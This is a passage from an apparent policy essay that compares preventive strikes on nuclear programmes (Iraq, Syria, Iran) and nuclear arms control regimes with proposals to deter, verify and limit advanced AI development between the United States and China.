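The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they seem to have done much less damage to the uranium Iran had already enriched. According to a Reuters report carried as Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was intact. Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going. But President Trump has repeatedly said the strikes completely destroyed the enriched uranium, according to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *IAEA issues new report on Iran's nuclear program* (2026).

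American estimates of the delay also varied. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July 2025 that it was closer to two years. The delay depends largely on whether Iran can recover the uranium and enrich it further in a small hidden plant, which inspectors would need to determine.

Iran responded to the bombing of its nuclear sites by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It refused to provide a report on its nuclear material, although its agreement with the agency required one. Inspectors could visit some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). European governments then reimposed UN sanctions.

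In early 2026 the United States tried compellence. Trump massed forces in the region and threatened new strikes while American negotiators demanded that Iran give up its uranium. Talks on 26 February ended without a breakthrough, and two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. This war also damaged nuclear facilities.

In its latest report, from 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it still does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material to a weapons programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). It has lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, in addition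 to the uranium enriched to 60%. Its inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that autumn. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that no talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work have started since the war began.

Before 2025, Iran had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade despite years of American and Israeli threats, but it had not built a bomb. The threats may have deterred Iran from building a bomb but not from enriching uranium. Another possible explanation is that Iran's leaders had not decided they wanted a bomb, and Iran has always denied seeking one. If the first explanation is right, a similar threat against intelligence recursion might deter a state from openly starting one but not from gathering the chips and AI systems it would need.

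Iran's reaction also matters for MAIM, under which inspections are meant to gradually replace threats. Iran was regularly inspected before the attacks and ended most of the inspections in response. The owners of an AI project that survived an attack could shut inspectors out just as easily. A threat that never had to be carried out might not have this effect, although it would still give frightened owners a reason to hide their work.

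### What the statistical studies found

After the 2007 attack on Syria, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to list every attack on a nuclear programme since 1941. They also included cases in which a government had seriously considered an attack, for example by asking another state to help. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) summarises the results of two studies based on these data.

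*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) examined why states attack nuclear programmes. States were most likely to attack the programmes of autocracies they had already fought. In the statistical model, the coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and another team later reproduced this result from the original data and code. An earlier version, a 2009 working paper by Fuhrmann and Kreps, challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. But it examined targets without nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence of what the United States and China would risk against each other.

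Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, compared 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. During the Gulf War, some of Iraq's nuclear plants escaped attack because the United States had not discovered them.

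The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very little evidence, because Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Specialists still disagree about whether the attack on Iraq caused any delay. Even a larger sample of attacks and near-attacks would not show how well threats deter, because it would leave out governments that never started a nuclear programme for fear of attack, or that gave one up before anyone planned to bomb it.

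Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that attacks worked best when the target was still far from building a bomb, which is when the attacker has the least justification under international law. Red lines for AI involve the same trade-off between acting early and having a clear justification.

In 2012 they doubted that bombing Iran would work, because its facilities were dispersed and some might be secret. Iran also depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq and Syria had, and its own engineers could rebuild. The surviving uranium and the missing fourth plant suggest these doubts were justified. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries first bombed each other's territory in 2024.

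In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. States with only a small programme may find rebuilding too expensive, while a state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and may want a weapon more after being attacked. She bases this hypothesis on a handful of cases. If it also holds for AI, sabotage would work best against a country that had just started building an AI industry, and worst against the United States and China.

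### Data centres as wartime targets

On 1 March, during the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a third in Bahrain to damage it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). AWS confirmed the damage, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

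AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Iran's strikes took two of the Emirati region's three zones offline. 404 Media reports in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* that about 60 services went down. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments.

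The disruption lasted well beyond the first day. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS's warning that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage. Later that month drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, although AWS did not say whether a drone had hit its buildings. The company helped customers move their work to other regions, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

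Iran's strikes confirm the MAIM proposal's claim that data centres above ground are physically vulnerable. They are much weaker evidence that an attack could stop the training of an advanced AI model. A bank is disrupted within seconds when its payment system fails, but an AI developer with enough chips elsewhere can resume training from a saved copy. Iran also did not disable an entire AI programme or show that it could find all of a programme's sites.

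The strikes also did not test whether governments would start a conflict over AI. Iran was already at war and was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Its drones could also reach Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but not data centres in the United States. China would have to decide whether to attack the American mainland in peacetime, knowing that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons.

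### Differences between nuclear and AI targets

Israel and the United States could attack Iraq, Syria and Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation. A target's nuclear weapons do not completely rule out such attacks. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, and that Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. But his survey includes no case in which one nuclear-armed state struck another's nuclear facilities. An attack by China or the United States on the other's data centres would therefore have no precedent in this record.

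An AI project would also be a different kind of target. Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. Iran had several plants, and bombing them still did not deal with its enriched uranium. Data centres roughly correspond to the enrichment plants, because they are large, expensive and slow to replace. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium, but it is much easier to preserve. Its owner can keep copies in many places, and any copy can run on whatever chips survive. Sabotage during training could prevent a dangerous model from existing, while an attack after training would mostly limit how many copies could run.

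Delaying a rival is more valuable in AI because AI develops faster than nuclear weapons did. Robert Johnson thought that setting back China's bomb by four or five years was not worth a war, since China would eventually build it anyway. In a close AI race, even a six-month delay could matter. But the attacker would have less time to identify the right target. American intelligence had watched China's nuclear programme for years and still misjudged which plant would fuel the bomb.

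Most of this history concerns attacks that governments carried out, rather than whether threats of attack deter. Israel's attack on Osirak should have made an Israeli threat against other reactors highly credible, yet Syria later built one in secret with North Korean help. Israel destroyed that reactor, so its policy succeeded as denial even though it had not deterred Syria from building one.

The 1994 North Korean crisis is closer to what MAIM's proponents hope for. Inspectors had found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants, and the United States considered bombing them. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later said it had been prepared to risk a war. The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, a bargain that limited the programme for several years. The bargain later collapsed, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The willingness to use force may have helped bring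 about the agreement, but so did the offer of something in return. Braut-Hegghammer thinks strikes are likely to be counterproductive in the long run unless the attacker also addresses the target's security concerns. Threats against AI projects would also need to come with assurances about the target's security.

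## What nuclear arms control offers as a precedent

Governments have also tried to limit nuclear weapons by agreement, and AI proposals borrow from several of these attempts. The Baruch Plan would have put atomic energy under international ownership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts who may have nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty limited defences against them, and the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another's territory from the air.

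Older nuclear arms control agreements are the best evidence of what rival states will let each other check, although nuclear arms control is now in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, as the previous two had.

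### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge what the plant was for. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the few it had.

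The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. The disagreement about sequence was hard to resolve because each proposal favoured the country that made it during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs while the Soviet Union admitted inspectors. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union, which had been working on a bomb during the negotiations, tested one in 1949.

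Some advocates want European states to promote an international organisation that would hold most of the world's frontier compute. Its design is much like that of the Baruch Plan, and it would also deny the superpowers a veto. The United States would have to share control of its computing power before it knew whether inspections in China worked, and China would have to admit inspectors while American companies still had the better models. The MIRI draft agreement avoids part of this problem by having both countries stop at the same time. But it lets each of them block action against itself, which Baruch thought would make any agreement worthless.

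### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but required them to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other state that joined promised not to acquire any. In return, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), those states got access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted IAEA inspections.

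In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries relied on American or Soviet protection and bombs are difficult to build. The treaty also suited both superpowers, which wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq violated the treaty while still a member.

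*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a close copy, called a Secure Chips Agreement. Under this 2025 proposal, members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

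An agreement of this kind could slow the spread of dangerous AI to other countries. It would do little about a race between the United States and China, because the NPT never limited the arsenals of the leading nuclear states, which needed separate treaties with each other. The NPT system also took decades to build. The IAEA dates from 1957 but gained much of its power to look for undeclared sites only in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) doubts that similar institutions for AI will have decades to develop.

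### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Neither country could defend its whole territory. Both governments expected that wider defences would lead the other side to build more missiles.

Each side checked the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them. A joint commission discussed complaints. Satellites were enough because a national missile defence needed enormous radars, which took years to build. In 1983 the United States spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Washington protested for six years before the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The dispute could last that long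 because a single unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no usable defence.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Until then, both sides had given up little by complying, since missile defence barely worked. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it.

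MAIM's ban on fortifying data centres follows this model. Rivals could probably spot a bunker under construction, as the United States spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar, but satellites would reveal little about backup copies or better cybersecurity. The ban would therefore be hardest to verify for the measures that best protect against covert sabotage, on which MAIM mainly relies.

### Open Skies

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet leadership dismissed the idea as spying. In 1992 NATO countries and former Warsaw Pact members revived it in a treaty, which took effect in 2002. Each member had to accept a yearly quota of unarmed flights over its territory at short notice. Officials from the observed country could travel on the plane, and all members could obtain the pictures.

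The Open Skies Treaty was meant to reassure countries, especially those without spy satellites, that their neighbours were not preparing an attack. It did not limit weapons. Members flew more than 1,500 observation missions, but Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. The United States left in 2020, citing these restrictions, and Russia left the following year.

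*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Open Skies in support of inspecting AI projects. Flights over data centres would add little, though, because commercial satellites can already photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. A rival would still need to know what the chips are computing. The paper also suggests putting an AI inspector inside the data centre, which would be far more intrusive than anything Open Skies required.

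The treaty's limit on camera resolution may be more useful. It capped resolution at 30 centimetres, which is sharp enough to tell a tank from a lorry but hides finer detail, so members could see what they had agreed to reveal and little else. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls for an equivalent in AI agreements, which he names "filterability". The inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can be guaranteed against a hostile government.

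### How the IAEA decides when to inspect

The IAEA's safeguards are the most developed system for catching a country that turns a civilian technology into a weapon. A country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries had accepted both comprehensive safeguards and the stronger 1997 rules. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

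The IAEA starts with a "significant quantity" when deciding how often to inspect. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the worst case, in which the country has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb.

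| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

Detection is timely if it comes before a state finishes converting nuclear material into bomb components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium much more often than fresh reactor fuel. The agency expects the risk of early detection to deter states from trying. It cannot punish them, so deterrence also depends on how other governments would respond.

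The system is less strict than these definitions suggest. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, emphasises that a bomb can be made with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, and that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which an underfunded agency could hardly afford. The agency's traditional goal for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium has been to detect a diversion within a month, although these materials in metal form can be converted into bomb components in only 7 to 10 days.

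Large plants are also hard to monitor. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities, could go unaccounted for. A state could take a little at a time and hide the loss within the measurement error. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion.

### What the equivalents would be for AI

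The obvious equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" is an amount of computation. The MIRI draft, for example, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. The IAEA can keep the same figure for decades because the plutonium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability needs.

Measurement error matters here too. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the work done by a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. The other 1% is equivalent to the work of 1,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days. The owner could then repeat this, because computing does not use up the chips.

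The nuclear system suits trained models even less well. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium diverted to a secret plant is missing from the declared one. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the same accounting would not reveal the copy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could reproduce the agency's institutional form "without its epistemic foundation". Inspectors would do better to monitor chips and training runs, and act before there is a dangerous model to copy.

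Conversion time would depend on where a country started, as it does for nuclear material. A country without advanced chips might need years. One with large commercial data centres would need the weeks or months that a training run takes. For a country whose AI could already automate AI research, it would be the time between starting that automated research and reaching superintelligence, which MAIM's proponents put at months to years and critics fear could be weeks.

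The table below shows how much this matters if the recursion starts just after an inspection and governments need a week to confirm a violation. The MIRI draft gives a country about a week to answer a complaint and admit inspectors.

| Time from recursion to superintelligence | Time left to respond, with monthly inspections | Time left to respond, with daily automatic reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | None (16 days too late) | 13 days |
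| 6 months | 143 days | 172 days |
| 2 years | 693 days | 722 days |

If a recursion takes six months or more, ordinary inspections leave time for negotiation and perhaps sanctions. If it takes three weeks, even daily reports leave less than two weeks to act, and sabotage or force might be the only response fast enough to work. An agreement would then depend on the same threats as MAIM.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that agreements relying on verification alone become unstable if states believe a short burst of cheating could be decisive. Near-real-time checks would help, because a state would have to finish cheating within hours to avoid detection, but other governments would still need time to respond. Daley adds that if monitors discover a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model,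 their report comes too late to serve as a warning.

Conversion time can also mean how long a country that breaks a pause would need to catch up with the leader. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The catch-up time in this model shrinks as compute grows, and the pause in the main example stops being enforceable after about 19 months. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that an agreement between near equals, as the United States and China are by most accounts, needs the best monitoring.

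All these calculations assume that inspectors know where the chips are. In Iraq, inspectors did not know about the secret nuclear sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that detecting hidden computing capacity is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as the threshold for dangerous AI falls.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

A country that is complying with an arms control agreement may still refuse inspectors because they could see other things it wants to keep secret. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, think this is the main obstacle to controlling AI. They base their argument on an earlier survey of how technology affected efforts to control 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform.

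How an arms control agreement can be verified depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter facilities. It also matters how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors will learn about much more than the weapons they came to check.

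| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits without inspections at first | Warships between the world wars: limits checked by each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Satellites and cyber weapons: almost no limits on the weapons themselves |

Long-range missiles became easier to monitor once they could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on these missiles, but the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft on the same rockets from the same sites. The United States therefore wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The two governments could tell them apart using satellites,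 and they agreed to limits without inspections.

Arms control for satellites became harder. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the late 1970s satellites served all of the armed forces and much of the economy. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the United States would not let Soviet inspectors near its most sensitive spacecraft.

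Nuclear power plants are better suited to inspection. A reactor's purpose can be hard to judge from outside, but an inspector inside one learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why countries accepted IAEA inspections. They place AI, along with satellites and cyber weapons, in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same AI model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and checking which one it is used for might require access to its code and training data.

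Their survey covered weapons and the vehicles that carry them. AI mostly improves other technologies, so applying their result to AI is an extrapolation. The argument also fits AI models better than chips, since large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Daley puts large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, where a fermenter may contain beer, vaccine or a biological weapon.

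A company could begin a recursion for purely commercial reasons, and rivals would be as alarmed as by a military project, so the line between military and civilian AI is not the most important one for superintelligence. A limit on every large training run, like the one in the MIRI draft, makes that distinction unnecessary. Inspectors might still learn too much, because a data centre that trains advanced models may also serve banks and intelligence agencies. Governments could reduce this exposure by requiring companies to train their largest models at separate sites, just as silos separated missiles from space rockets. Separate sites would also be clearer targets for sabotage.

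Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar arrangement for weapons, in which leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military AI to carry digital watermarks or run on distinctive chips and isolated networks. Companies might join to win government contracts, and countries outside the cartel would have to follow its rules to buy the best military AI. The cartel would make weapons easier to monitor but would not limit how capable AI became.

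They say such an arrangement could survive some cheating only if the cheat's advantage is fairly small and can't be kept secret for long. They assume that the first country to build AGI will not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. Arms control is therefore more promising if Mazarr is right about gradual progress than if MAIM's proponents are right about a sudden lead. The prospect of a sudden lead would make an agreement more necessary, but it would also give governments more reason to break it.

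Better monitoring technology may not resolve disputes over verification. Daley describes a cycle in which a country that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, raising doubts about its compliance. Domestic opponents use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI could speed up the cycle, because a system good enough to detect a secret training run could also infer a laboratory's schedule and weaknesses from harmless-looking records.

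In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviets offered three. According to Daley, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than results of the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

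### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments are far from negotiating an inspection system. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

According to the White House, the two countries agreed at the September meeting to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. China's more general account was that the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which must stay under human control. The dialogue's name is misleading because, by the White House's account, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"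 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

The dialogue and the channel do not limit AI development, and neither includes verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely.

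Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

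After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The commitment extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, and neither side has explained how the other could check it.

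The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone stifle it. Xi has called for international cooperation and promoted open-source AI. In its latest five-year plan, China also aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

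In these statements, neither government endorsed deterring the other from developing advanced AI. Neither named a level of AI that it would refuse to tolerate or threatened to sabotage a project that reached it. Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but this is an attempt to stay ahead and sets no limit on what China may develop. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and upset the strategic balance, but it did not threaten to attack data centres.

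Researchers have proposed further confidence-building measures. Daley considers an agreement to declare training runs above a certain size in advance, with monitors checking the declarations. Each side would be warned of the other's large runs without having to stop its own. He thinks this is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. One precedent is the 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Two AI rivals could also test monitoring methods together before negotiating any limits. Scientists from many countries did this for the monitoring of nuclear tests, but their work took two decades.

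An incident channel could be useful sooner. If a data centre failed during a crisis, its owner's government could ask whether the other side was responsible before deciding how to respond. The other side might not answer, however. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had lost control of an AI system would have good reason to warn its rival, but it might keep quiet if it expected the rival to respond by attacking its data centres.

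## How likely a preventive attack on an AI project is

Estimates of the danger differ partly because they cover different events. Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance that China will set American AI back by at least six months, whether by hacking, covert sabotage or open force. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND judge that the probability of war over AGI is low. Both could be right, because a government might hack a rival's data centres for years without bombing one.

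### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer was that each government has private information about its own strength and reason to exaggerate it. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and a cyberattack might already have compromised one side without its knowledge, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

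The commitment problem arises even when neither side is hiding anything. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise its rival a fair share, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it can take more. So the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 20 from the war. One state is in decline but would still have a 60% chance of winning now. By fighting now, it can expect 60% of 300, minus 20, which is 160.

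If the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 10% in the second period, the most the rising state can offer it is the whole of the first 100. After that, the rising state need concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 10% of the remaining 200, minus the 20 lost in fighting, or zero. Waiting therefore gets the declining state at most 100, less than it expects from war, so it attacks. The rising state expects only 100 from the war, so both would do better if the declining state got 180 and the rising state 120. But 80 of the 180 would have to come from later periods, when the rising state would no longer have any reason to hand it over.

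If the declining state's chance will fall only to 50%, it can count on 80 from the later periods, so waiting can yield up to 180. Its rival can then keep the peace by giving it at least 80 of the first 100. In this example, the rival cannot concede enough to prevent an attack if the declining state's chance will fall below 40%.

Robert Powell's 2006 article "War as a Commitment Problem" traced several seemingly different causes of war to this mechanism. The danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival at each step, but in a sudden shift the rival may lose more than any concessions made in advance could make up for. Mazarr and the proponents of MAIM disagree about how fast AI would shift power, since Mazarr expects gradual progress and they fear an intelligence recursion.

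A government could try to escape the problem by making its promises binding, as Patell and Guest propose. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states do this. Increasing each side's losses from war also works. If each side in the example lost 100 from the war instead of 20, the declining state would expect only 80 from fighting. It would do better to take the first 100 and accept its decline, even if it trusted none of its rival's promises.

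### RAND's framework for preventive attacks

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes these in his newsletter from the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

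According to passages reproduced in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the pressure to attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first state's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to take risks.

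Evidence from nuclear programmes and AI development suggests that sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it. A delay may be enough for a state that needs only a few months to catch up, but it is a weak reason to start a war. The RAND study recommends that developers carry out AGI development in dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that an attacker cannot cripple it by hitting a few sites. An attack would then take more resources and be less effective, which is why MAIM's proponents object to hardening.

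The fourth variable is whether a government expects its rival to attack or make extreme demands once the rival is stronger. This explains why Britain is not planning to bomb American data centres, although an American superintelligence would leave Britain as helpless as China. China and the United States have more reason than most to expect an attack or extreme demands from each other, but they also trade heavily and have avoided fighting each other directly since the Korean War.

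According to the study, leaders would launch a preventive attack only if they believed that a rival's AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that the rival was committed to their destruction, and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war. Few governments are likely to hold all three beliefs at once, which helps explain the low overall estimate.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is the reverse of MAIM, under which the state that is behind attacks the leader. The finding makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, and may have better weapons and better defences against retaliation. A state that is behind would be relying on a forecast and attacking a stronger opponent. American officials were in the leader's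 position when they considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, though they decided against it.

If this finding is right, the risk of a preventive attack does not end when somebody builds AGI first. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another study of preventive action, likewise warns of this risk both before and after AGI appears. It adds that uncertainty could lead leaders to attack because they fear the worst, or to hold back because they cannot tell how large or how close the threat is.

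Clark concludes that the more thoroughly government advisers persuade leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, the more likely those leaders may be to use force. This is a particular problem for MAIM's supporters, who want governments to understand both the stakes and how they could attack one another's projects. But keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be better, since they would also neglect the risks of accidents and misuse.

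### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

Fearon discusses the danger of war over AGI in his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He worries less about war between great powers than about AGI helping small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons or run subversion campaigns that weaken whole societies.

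If nuclear deterrence would survive even a large lead in AI, as he believes, a preventive war looks unattractive. A nuclear-armed state that falls behind has less to fear from waiting, and it risks destruction if it attacks a nuclear-armed leader. Neither consideration would protect a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

Leaders may see things differently, though. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Delaney gives a reason to think that Chinese leaders, at least, will not be too far wrong. He expects China to track American AI closely and competently, and he doubts that American companies can keep it out. But even good intelligence about a model's abilities would not show Chinese leaders whether those abilities could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

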